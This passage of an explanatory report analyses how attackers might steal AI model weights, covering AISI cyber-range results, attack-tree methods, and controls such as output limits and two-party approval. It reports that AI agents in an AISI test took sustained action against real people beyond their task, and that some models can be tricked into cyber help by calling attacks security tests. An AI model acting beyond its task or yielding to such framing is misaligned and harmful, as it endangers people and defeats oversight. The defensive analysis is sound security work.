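Both networks were poorly defended, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table's exact counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

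| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

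GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI and its partners had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

Real attackers would face obstacles that the models didn't. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, and Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they had no login details. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise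 any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Finding new software flaws takes more skill. The testing company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. On the OASIS scale, an attacker who can exploit unpublished flaws is an "expert", so someone who can get such a model to cooperate may be able to do expert work without expert knowledge.

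Ratings of attackers' skill may also need updating more often. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI warns that these estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more and aren't forecasts. Even so, a skill score a developer gave a criminal group a year ago probably reflects the members' own skill better than what they can now do with a model.

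### Cheaper attempts and cheaper waiting

An attacker using an AI model can pay for persistence by the attempt instead of through staff salaries. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 would cover 59 such runs. At that price, even a model that usually fails can be useful. The April version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones 30 percent of the time, so five independent attempts would have had an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

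But a model's attempts are no more independent than a human attacker's. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so paying for another fifty runs might well have wasted money. AISI's earlier tests also didn't penalise models for setting off alerts.

AI assistance doesn't necessarily make attackers persist against one target, either. The attacker in Amazon's account moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones, and AI probably reduced the work of finding the next victim. An AI developer can hope that an attacker who will take anybody's data will give up, but it can't expect the same of one who specifically wants its model.

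AI can similarly make long, patient attacks less expensive. The middle estimate for the XZ Utils attack was about four years of one person's work, or $600,000. If AI had done nine-tenths of that work at negligible cost, ten such projects would have cost about as much as one did without it. The attacker would still have had to wait nearly as long to gain the maintainer's trust, with about the same risk that something would go wrong in the meantime.

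An incident at AISI, first reported in August, suggests that agents can keep up this kind of effort against people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents in a cyber test "took sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they had the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its security. AISI describes this as one of several incidents across the sector. In 2026, AI agents became intruders without anyone planning it, and their profile matches no tier of human attackers.

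AI can also reduce the need for patience, because an attacker who can break in within three hours has less reason to spend months preparing. But a fast attack may be easier to detect. The FBI says ARTEX generates noisy traffic that may trigger alerts. A fast break-in doesn't speed up the theft itself if the developer limits outgoing data.

### Access through a false identity

The best evidence that AI can help attackers gain insider access comes from North Korea's remote IT workers. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which probably limited how many it could send out. Anthropic found workers who seemed unable to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally in English without Claude. They still passed technical interviews and kept their jobs, some of which were at Fortune 500 companies, according to public reports.

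AI helped them stay employed as well as get hired. Interview preparation made up only 10 percent of their activity on Claude, and Anthropic judged that about 80 percent of their activity was consistent with having a job. The company also thinks each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once. A government that wants to place people at AI companies may therefore need fewer skilled recruits.

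This still falls far short of access to model weights. Most of the workers' activity involved the visible parts of websites and apps. AI might help a worker perform well enough to earn a promotion, but a manager still has to grant wider access. A worker who relies on AI for every conversation may also struggle if the employer insists on meeting in person.

Attackers have also used AI to imitate people on video. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports Amazon's finding that one ARTEX campaign used deepfakes (fake video or audio produced in real time) to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. It gives no success rate. Attackers could use similar deepfakes to pose as an employee who has lost their password, which would make a familiar trick more convincing.

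Attackers can also get in through suppliers. According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. It can also map which organisations trust one another, so an attacker can reach a well-secured company by first breaking into a less secure one. A developer with excellent security on its own servers may therefore still be exposed through a contractor's forgotten website.

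Someone who already has inside access may gain even more from AI. The models in AISI's tests could reach the target network from the start, which is closer to an employee's position than to an outsider's. The disgruntled engineer in the invented example had the most access and the least skill, and a model could supply some of the missing skill. An employee who can read design documents but not the weights might use a model to get wider permissions, which could previously have required a skilled accomplice.

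The employee would still have to get the model to cooperate and avoid detection while it worked. AI, like money, can't increase the number of people who have permission to copy the weights.

### Legal power, physical force and exposure

AI makes little difference to a state's power to enforce a court order or arrest a data centre's manager. A language model might help a criminal forge a court order or imitate a police officer on the phone, and an employee who believed the criminal might hand over data. That works only until somebody calls the court or the police station to check, whereas a state that can make arrests doesn't have to rely on deception.

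Physical attacks also need people at the scene. AI might help an attacker find out where an engineer lives, but somebody still has to go to the house. The attacks that Anthropic, Amazon and the FBI described took place over computer networks, so they provide little evidence about whether AI helps with physical ones.

AI's effect on risk tolerance depends on whether the attacker was held back by cost or by fear of being identified. In the earlier example, the attacker that would lose 2,000 if identified stayed away because it expected a net loss of 10 even with the quiet method. If AI removed the attack's cost of 10, that attacker would only break even. Cheap AI therefore encourages attackers with little to lose more than it encourages cautious ones.

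It isn't clear whether AI makes attackers easier or harder to identify. Anthropic says that code written with AI reflects the model's patterns, which makes attribution harder. A shared tool is also weaker evidence of who the attacker is, and Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that both criminals and states use ARTEX. But attackers who use a commercial AI service leave records with a company that may be looking for them. Anthropic banned several of the accounts in its report this way. Attackers can avoid leaving these records by running an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines.

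### Does AI level attackers or favour the strongest?

On one reading, AI narrows the differences in skill between attackers, so their other attributes matter more. The ransomware seller and the ARTEX campaigns support this. Anthropic argues that old assumptions about how an attacker's sophistication relates to the complexity of an attack "no longer hold". If nearly everyone can use an expert's methods, a defender learns more by asking which attackers have access, patience or the power to send police.

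Equal skill wouldn't necessarily make attackers harder to rank. In the simple model with seven independent attributes, one attacker dominates the other in 1.6 percent of pairs. If all attackers had the same skill, only six attributes would differ, and the figure would rise to 3.1 percent. The four invented attackers would remain incomparable with one another. But defenders could no longer use skill as a shortcut for judging how dangerous an attacker is overall.

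On the other reading, the best models go only to selected users, and powerful attackers will get them first. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* explains that Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to selected partners and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could secure that software before similar tools spread. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

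These restrictions matter only if the models anyone can get are worse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. It was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which had completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average. Even a modest gap between models can determine whether an attack on a well-defended target succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor solved it in every completed run.

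Restricting access to models without safeguards could favour attackers with legal power over a developer or inside access more than those with large budgets. At $168 a run, even RAND's amateur with $1,000 could pay for five. AISI found that models did better with larger computing budgets, so money still helps, but the main barrier is permission to use the model without its safeguards. A wealthy criminal syndicate can't simply buy that permission, but a state with power over an AI developer might be able to demand it, and an insider might already have it.

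Attackers can also get around the restrictions. Anthropic found that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese targets, including telecoms companies and government databases. Amazon described thieves who stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used the models to search for more keys. If ten attempts to trick Astra each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one worked. OpenAI's monitoring should lower that chance, since OpenAI can restrict an account after the first few attempts.

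The two readings apply to different targets. ARTEX can use leading closed models, but the FBI found that its users mostly choose cheap DeepSeek models, which are capable enough and don't seem to refuse when users describe an attack as a security test. AI has already made the skill needed to attack neglected systems much less scarce. A leading AI developer should be a harder target, so an attacker may need one of the best models, and relatively few people can use those without restrictions.

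That advantage may not last long. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the abilities shown in the Zero Energy test during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Defenders will also have better models by then, but they will have to use them to find and fix their own weaknesses in time. A developer whose weights will still be worth stealing in 2028 shouldn't rely on today's restrictions to keep less skilled attackers from becoming more capable.

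## How can a threat model use attributes instead of a rank?

AI can raise an attacker's skill without adding to its patience or legal reach. Whether the added skill makes the attacker more dangerous depends on what each way of stealing the weights requires. A developer can map these requirements with an attack tree.

### Opening a safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it's easy to open later. The thief needs only one of these, so the goal is an OR node.

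Learning the combination splits again into finding it written down or getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the thief has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

The analyst estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Eavesdropping, for example, requires both listening in and getting the owner to say the combination, so if those steps cost $20,000 and $40,000, eavesdropping costs $60,000.

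In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe is to cut it open, which costs $10,000 and requires special equipment. For a thief without that equipment, the analyst removes cutting and every other route that needs it. The cheapest remaining route is to bribe somebody who knows the combination, for $20,000.

Schneier then imagines paying that person more, which raises the price of a bribe by $60,000, to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

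The same attack tree can serve for many attackers, because each attacker's attributes determine which branches matter. Schneier points out that organised criminals may pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anybody. The estimates for each step can also depend on the attacker. In O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, part of a guide to building secure servers, the estimates in a sample tree are based on an attacker who hires other people to do the work. For an attacker who already has the skills, time might be a better measure of each step than price.

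### Four attackers and four routes to the weights

A similar tree can be used for the four invented attackers from the discussion of dominance. Suppose there are four routes to a developer's weights: remote intrusion, copying by an employee, a compromised supplier and a legal order. Each route has minimum scores, also invented, and an attacker must meet all of them to use that route.

| Route | Minimum scores | Engineer | Patient group | Syndicate | State |
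|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Skill 4, budget 3, patience 2 | 1, 0, 1: no | 3, 2, 4: no | 3, 3, 1: no | 4, 4, 4: yes |
| Copying by an employee | Access 4, risk tolerance 3 | 4, 3: yes | 1, 2: no | 1, 4: no | 3, 1: no |
| Compromised supplier | Skill 3, patience 4 | 1, 1: no | 3, 4: yes | 3, 1: no | 4, 4: yes |
| Legal order | Reach 4 | 0: no | 0: no | 1: no | 4: yes |
| Routes open | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
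| Total of all seven scores | | 10 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

The engineer has the lowest total but can still steal the weights. The group and the syndicate have the same total, yet only the group has a route. The state has the highest total and the most routes, but a developer who closed all three would still be exposed to the engineer.

Suppose AI raises everyone's skill by one point, up to the maximum of 4. No attacker gains a new route. The group and the syndicate are now skilled enough for remote intrusion, but the group still lacks the budget and the syndicate still lacks the patience. If AI also raises everyone's patience by one point, the syndicate can attempt one. A developer who tracked only skill would miss this second change.

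The profiles assume the attackers work alone. If the syndicate bribed the engineer, its access score would rise to 4, and it already has the risk tolerance to use that access.

The example shows which thefts are possible under these assumptions, but it can't show how often anyone would attempt them or how many real attackers resemble the engineer.

The syndicate also looks harmless only because the tree is limited to four routes. If it had a fifth, kidnapping an employee, that needed a budget of 2 and a risk tolerance of 4, the syndicate would be the only one of the four attackers able to use it. Schneier suggests giving a finished tree to somebody else to add to, possibly over several months, and admits that an analyst may still forget an attack. Forgetting a route can be worse than estimating a cost badly, because it can remove an attacker from the analysis.

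### Would the attack pay?

An attacker who can use a route may still decide that it isn't worth it. In 2006, Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, adapted attack trees to attackers who want a profit. Experts estimate the cost of each step, its chance of success and the penalties the attacker can expect. The expected outcome of an attack is

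−Costs + p × (Gains − π) − (1 − p) × π₋

Here p is the chance of success, π is the average penalty after a successful attack, and π₋ is the average penalty after a failed one. This extends the earlier rule for choosing an attack by letting the penalty depend on whether the attack succeeds. An OR node takes its values from the branch with the highest expected outcome. An AND node adds the costs and multiplies the chances of success. If the outcome at the top of the tree is negative, the method treats the attack as unlikely.

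In Buldas and colleagues' main example, a competitor wants to steal a software company's unfinished code and get a product to market first, which would be worth $6 million. They based the example on a real company but changed all the numbers.

| How the competitor gets the code | Cost | Chance of success | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a programmer | $1,000,000 | 9% | −$561,000 |
| Hire a hacker | $11,000 | 0.27% | $4,289 |
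| Hire a robber | $101,000 | 45% | $2,489,000 |

Robbery is the best choice by far. The competitor must also spend $1 million turning the code into a product, and may be caught using it. Including this expense and risk lowers the expected outcome to $319,000, but the attack is still profitable.

The company can buy one of two security packages. A $2 million package halves the robber's chance of getting in and obtaining the code, which turns the competitor's expected gain into an expected loss of $896,000. A $1 million package doubles the chance of catching the robber but leaves the competitor with an expected gain of $219,000. Buldas and colleagues therefore recommend the more expensive one.

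This recommendation depends on counting the costs and penalties of both halves of the plan, which oddly assumes that the competitor would develop the product even after failing to get the code. If the competitor stops when the robbery fails, the same figures give the competitor an expected gain of about $577,000 even with the more expensive package, so neither package would be enough. Lenin, Willemson and Sari report in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees* that researchers later developed a version of the method in which the attacker takes the steps in a set order.

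Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are expert estimates, and argue that an estimate to the nearest order of magnitude is often good enough. That is reasonable for choosing between the three ways to get the code, because robbery is by far the best of them, but not for deciding whether the whole plan is profitable. If the robber's chance of getting in and obtaining the code is 40 percent instead of 50, the competitor's expected gain of $319,000 becomes an expected loss of $167,000.

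The method can also miss the best attack, because it picks the best option at each OR node without considering the rest of the tree. An analyst can avoid this by checking every combination of choices, but a tree with 20 two-way choices has more than a million combinations.

### Profiles that work with any target

The 2006 method doesn't limit what an attacker can spend. Lenin and colleagues added such limits in 2014. They argue that an ordinary attack tree assumes an attacker who can carry out every attack in it.

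In this method, the analyst describes each attack step by its cost, difficulty and required time, and each attacker by budget, skill and available time. A computer program discards any set of steps that costs more than the attacker's budget or includes a step too difficult or too slow for that attacker. It then searches for the most profitable of the remaining sets.

Each extra step doubles the number of possible sets, so the program doesn't check them all. Instead it uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a random selection of sets, combines and alters them, keeps the most profitable ones, and stops when the results no longer improve. Lenin and colleagues ran the program on randomly generated trees with up to 100 basic steps. They found that adding one attacker profile hardly slowed it down, although each further profile needs its own run. If the program finds no attack, the analyst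 can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it.

Describing attackers and targets separately makes the threat model easier to update. A developer who thinks a new AI model has made a group more skilled can change one number and rerun the analysis. RAND's feasibility scores combine attacker and target, so each new type of attacker needs a new score for each of the 38 attack vectors, whereas a profile needs only seven scores. Profiles take more work to set up, though, because giving each vector a minimum for every attribute could take 266 judgements, compared with 190 scores for RAND's five categories.

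A strict minimum may also be too crude. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, in *TRESPASS*, which describes a European research project, compare it with a formula in which the chance of success rises gradually with skill:

P = e^(β−δ) / (1 + e^(β−δ))

Here β is the attacker's skill and δ is the difficulty of the step. The chance of success is 50 percent when they are equal. In one example, the attacker can either carry out two steps within its ability or crack a password that is slightly too hard for it. A strict minimum allows only the two-step attack, but the formula gives that attack a 31 percent chance and the password a 38 percent chance, so cracking the password is the better route.

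In the example with four routes, the same formula would give an attacker who is one point short on skill a 27 percent chance of succeeding at that step. None of the four routes requires persistence, but under this formula a persistent attacker could make up for the missing point.

Effort can matter in a similar way. *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, by Pieters and Davarynejad, criticises existing attack trees for treating how much an attacker invests in a step as unrelated to that step's chance of success. It proposes a framework in which investing more can raise that chance.

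### Simulating the attacker's decisions

An attacker may change its plans after a step succeeds or fails. *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)* (LeMay, Ford and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that simulates these decisions one at a time.

The analyst lists the possible attack steps. For each one, the analyst records the access, knowledge and skill it requires, how long it takes, what it costs, and its chances of success and detection. The attacker's profile includes its skills, the access and knowledge it starts with, and the value it places on each goal. The profile also rates how much the attacker cares about cost, payoff and detection.

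At each point, the program finds the steps the attacker can attempt and scores them:

attractiveness = w_C × C + w_P × P + w_D × D

C, P and D stand for cost, payoff and the chance of detection, converted to a common scale on which higher is better for the attacker. The w terms are the attacker's weights. The program looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the most attractive step, with doing nothing always an option. It then picks the step's result at random according to the estimated chances, updates the attacker's access and knowledge, and repeats until time runs out.

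LeMay and colleagues tested ADVISE on two designs for an industrial control system, the kind that runs power grids and pipelines. One design puts a database of operating data on the company's office network, while the other puts it in a separate zone between the office network and the control network. Four of the five simulated attackers wanted the data, and the fifth, a terrorist organisation, wanted to take over the control server.

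| Attacker | Weights on cost, payoff and detection | Database on the office network | Database in a separate zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | 0.01, 0.40, 0.59 | Gets the data | Gets the data, but takes longer |
| Lone hacker | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | Gets the data | Doesn't try |
| Disgruntled employee | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | Gets the data much faster than the nation-state | Doesn't try |
| Disgruntled administrator | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | Gets the data | Gets the data just as easily |
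| Terrorist organisation | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | Takes over the control server | No change |

The employee beats the nation-state on the first design, because logging in to the office network is faster than hacking in from the internet. On the second, the nation-state still succeeds, but the employee lacks the skill to reach the data and doesn't try. The order of the two attackers therefore depends on the network, which a rank assigned in advance can't reflect. The administrator has the same weights as the employee but has the technical skill to reach the data, so moving it makes no difference.

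These results illustrate how a ranking can change, but they aren't evidence about real employees or governments. The simulated employee is fast because the analysts assumed that logging in is fast. The case study also can't show what patience adds, because every attacker planned four steps ahead and each simulation covered only 500 minutes. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps planned, so a 29-month operation like the one against XZ Utils would be hard to model in much detail.

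### Keeping every attack worth considering

In ADVISE, an analyst must choose weights for each attacker. *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains* (Fila and Wideł, 2019) uses no weights. It discards an attack only if another is no more demanding on any attribute and less demanding on at least one. The remaining attacks are called *Pareto optimal*. The paper's trees also include defences and the ways an attacker can get around them.

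At an OR node, the program pools the attacks from all the branches and removes any that another attack dominates. At an AND node, it combines each attack from one branch with each attack from the other, then removes the dominated ones. To combine two attacks, it might add their costs and take the higher of their skill levels, since somebody who can do the harder step can also do the easier one.

The program must not count a repeated step twice. In one example, a thief needs both a username and a password to log in to somebody's bank account. A single phishing attack can get both, but a simple calculation up the tree counts it as two attacks, so it gives the fastest theft a time of 135 instead of the correct 125.

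Fila and Wideł applied their method to customers who tamper with electricity meters to lower their bills. Their tree had 68 nodes and five attributes: money, time, and three kinds of skill (cybersecurity, technical and social). With no defences in place, four combinations of demands were Pareto optimal. One came from spending €14 to build a device that connects to the meter, which takes advanced technical skill. Two came from coercing a technician, and the faster of these also required basic technical skill. The fourth came from getting hired as a technician.

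An analyst who looked only at cost would have overlooked the €14 device, because the other three attacks cost nothing. A customer's profile narrows the list further. For example, a customer with the necessary technical skill but no social skill could use only the device.

Background checks on new employees removed the option of getting hired but left the other three. Adding a password requirement and a limit on failed logins removed none of them. Seven people with basic knowledge of the technology had agreed on the input values, so a different group might have reached different results. The analysis also had no attribute for risk tolerance, and it counted coercion as free even though coercion could put the customer in prison.

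Adding more attributes can make the list of Pareto optimal results too long to be useful. In a test on a tree with 46 nodes, Fila and Wideł found five such results with three attributes and 2,151 with seven. Dominance is rare among attackers with many attributes for the same reason. An analyst can shorten the list by leaving out attributes or adding weights, but then has to decide again what matters most.

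More recent work extends these ideas to the defender's choices. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) uses Pareto optimality to compare the defender's costs with those of an attacker who responds optimally. A developer could use this comparison to see how much each increase in its spending would add to an attacker's costs. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis with different budgets and attacker profiles. Its profiles rank the attacker's objectives, for example placing reading secret files ahead of altering other data. They would be less useful to a developer that already knows the attacker wants the weights and needs to know how the attacker could get them.

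### Checking the models against real attacks

None of these studies tested whether real attackers choose the routes that the models predict. Buldas and colleagues say they used their method several times in practice and found it very suitable, but don't compare its predictions with later attacks. Lenin and colleagues measured how fast their program ran on random trees and left real cases for future work. The electricity-meter study used a realistic problem but didn't check which methods dishonest customers use. Pieters and colleagues acknowledge that security risk is hard to measure meaningfully, and cite a 2009 survey whose title calls quantified security "a weak hypothesis".

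A single ranking doesn't avoid this problem, since RAND's feasibility scores are also expert estimates. But a detailed model can look more reliable than its inputs justify. A developer should vary the uncertain estimates and check whether the conclusion changes. In the example with four routes, the engineer can copy the weights whatever their skill and budget scores, so errors in those two scores don't affect the conclusion.

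A developer could test some routes by giving hired security testers an ordinary employee's account, a fixed budget and a deadline, then comparing the route they take with the threat model's prediction. It couldn't realistically use this method to test a legal order or a supplier attack that takes years to prepare, so its estimates for those routes would still depend on expert judgement and past cases.

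## Which security controls answer which attributes?

An attack tree shows what an attacker needs for each route to the weights, and a security control raises one or more of those requirements. For example, patching software means an intruder needs more skill, and requiring a second approver means a disloyal employee needs an accomplice. A control does little against an attacker who can meet the higher requirement or take a route that avoids it.

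| Attribute | Controls | What the attacker then needs | Who can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and budget | Patching; less software exposed to attack | A zero-day, or the money to buy one | An employee with permission to copy the weights |
| Insider access | Two-person approval; restricted interfaces | An accomplice, or a way around the approval system | Colluding employees; intruders who exploit a flaw in the system |
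| Patience | Verified builds; repeated supplier checks; output limits | A plan that survives every check, or years of unnoticed copying | Anyone who can avoid suppliers and carry the weights out on a drive |
| Persistence | Monitoring; lockout | Success within a few attempts | An attacker whose first attempt works |
| Legal and physical reach | Guards; tamper evidence; divided keys | More force, or power over several key holders | A state with power over the whole company; remote hackers |
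| Risk tolerance | Logs that help investigators identify the thief | Willingness to be identified | Attackers with little to lose |

### Raising the skill and access a thief needs

Patching removes flaws that are already public, so an attacker has to find a new flaw or buy one. The attacker in Amazon's account of the FortiGate break-ins repeatedly failed against patched systems. A smaller attack surface helps even against experts, because nobody can exploit a flaw in a program that isn't there. One way to reduce the attack surface, described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is to block any program on a staff device that isn't on an approved list.

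None of this stops an employee who can already copy the weights, so Anthropic uses two-party control. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

In the earlier example, 50 employees each had a 2 percent chance of being willing to steal the weights. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one is willing, but only a 26 percent chance that at least two are. The two must also find each other. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 49 employees, a thief with one accomplice will be assigned that accomplice about 2 percent of the time. These figures assume that honest approvers check each request properly. An approver who agrees to everything adds no protection, and an intruder who controls both accounts doesn't need a willing employee.

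A restricted interface lets researchers use a model or run approved experiments, but not read the weights file. This reduces the number of people who could steal the weights. If only five employees can copy them, the chance that at least two are willing to steal them falls to 0.4 percent.

### Limiting patient and persistent attackers

To verify a build, a developer checks that the finished program comes from the reviewed source code. In the XZ Utils attack, someone who compared the downloadable package with the public source could have noticed the code that activated the backdoor, although such packages often contain harmless extra files. Checking the signature wouldn't have helped, because Jia Tan had a genuine key.

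Checking a supplier only when a company first hires it does little to stop an attacker who plans to behave well for two years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for continuous assessment of suppliers, inspection of components for tampering, and similar requirements for the suppliers' own contractors. It also calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each connection between sites, so that compromising one manufacturer isn't enough. A patient attacker can still wait for checks to become lax, or add a flaw that looks like an honest mistake.

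Lockout limits the number of attempts. If the product in the Common Criteria example had locked after ten wrong guesses, the thief would have had a 0.2 percent chance of finding the number. But anyone can then lock out a legitimate user by deliberately guessing wrong.

Monitoring makes failed attempts risky, because each one may expose the attacker and end the campaign. Decoys can add to this risk. The safeguard plans that Anthropic (2026) lists include fake model weights as decoys, which nobody has an honest reason to open. But an insider whose first request looks normal may never trigger an alert.

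### Guards, divided keys and logs

Guards and locked entrances delay a thief until help arrives. For rooms where protected material is accessible, Thiergart and colleagues adopt a US government rule that somebody must respond to an alarm within five minutes. That response may be fast enough against burglars, but guards can't hold off an army and may have to let the police in.

Tamper evidence shows that somebody has opened a device, and some devices also erase their keys when this happens. Tamper evidence is particularly important for AI chips, because the weights are usually unencrypted inside the chip while it computes. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips to resist tampering, but point out that the security guarantees of commercial chips don't cover physical attacks.

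A developer can also divide a decryption key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. If an attacker had an independent 5 percent chance of coercing each holder, it would have about a 0.1 percent chance of getting three shares. The chances aren't independent if all five holders live in one country, so they should be spread across countries. Even then, a state with power over the developer's headquarters could order the developer to assemble the key. Dividing the key also doesn't protect against someone who seizes a machine running the model and can get inside the chip, because the key is in use on that machine.

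Logs help only if they record which person took each action, the intruder can't alter them, and the developer keeps them longer than the longest intrusions last. Even then, they deter only attackers who have something to lose from being identified. Logging is therefore more useful against the developer's own staff than against a group like Lapsus$.

### How an output limit turns theft into a test of patience

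The time needed to copy the weights over a network is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Two terabytes of weights would take 20 days to copy at 100 gigabytes a day and 2,000 days, or about 5.5 years, at 1 gigabyte a day. Greater hacking skill doesn't shorten this time unless it lets the attacker bypass the limit on the transfer rate.

The table shows how this changes if the thief settles for a smaller copy, uses several exits or has to hide among normal traffic. The last column uses the XZ estimate's assumption of a 3 percent chance each month that something spoils the plan.

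| What the thief does | Time at 100 GB a day | Time at 1 GB a day | Chance of finishing at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the full 2 TB | 20 days | 5.5 years | 13% |
| Makes a quantised copy a quarter of the size | 5 days | 1.4 years | 61% |
| Uses five exits, each with its own limit | 4 days | 1.1 years | 67% |
| Uses only a tenth of the limit to avoid attention | 200 days | 55 years | Almost none |

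A limit of 100 gigabytes a day wouldn't stop many spies, since the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data lasted 122 days. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, an intruder who stayed for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM cases, would get about a fifth of the file. But as the second row of the table shows, the developer has to base the limit on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, and stop intruders from running a program that makes one.

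An intruder with an administrator's permissions could raise a limit enforced by software. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit that would still work if the other defences failed. They would send larger transfers on encrypted physical media, which a thief could steal but could not read without the key.

The limit also applies to legitimate users. If a token of text takes four bytes, 1 gigabyte is about 250 million tokens, so a company couldn't serve a very popular model through one such connection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a model that a company uses for its own research, but they concede that even there the limit may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. Anthropic adopted a less strict version in 2025. It called its limits preliminary and expected them eventually to become low enough that an intruder would struggle to copy the weights before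 being detected.

### Which attackers does Anthropic plan for?

Anthropic's output limits were part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard was meant to make Anthropic highly protected against most attackers, and it listed those attackers.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days |
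| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders and those compromised by a state |

The list is more informative than a rank because the same state can be in or out of scope depending on whether it has singled out Anthropic. But the labels for insiders are misleading because they are based on access rather than skill. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The disgruntled engineer in the invented example, with a skill score of 1 and an access score of 4, would count as sophisticated and fall outside the standard.

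Anthropic left out the targeted state programmes and the ten groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning is harder to apply to insiders, who could leak the weights to a group that is in scope. Before 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version history. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened the exclusion eight days before Opus 4's release.

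The timing looks convenient, although Anthropic described the revision as minor. In its defence, two-party control applies to exactly the people the standard excludes, so Anthropic was trying to stop them even though it wouldn't promise that it could.

### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

AI developers often run their models on machines owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, whose employees may be able to reach the hardware. A critic argued in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that these employees aren't "insiders" as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) uses the term. If so, the policy would cover them as possible corporate spies, and Anthropic would have to be highly protected against them.

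An Anthropic employee replied publicly that his impression was that the company did meet the standard. He counted staff at partner companies as in scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The critic still thought the policy might exclude hundreds of people outside Anthropic by treating them as sophisticated insiders.

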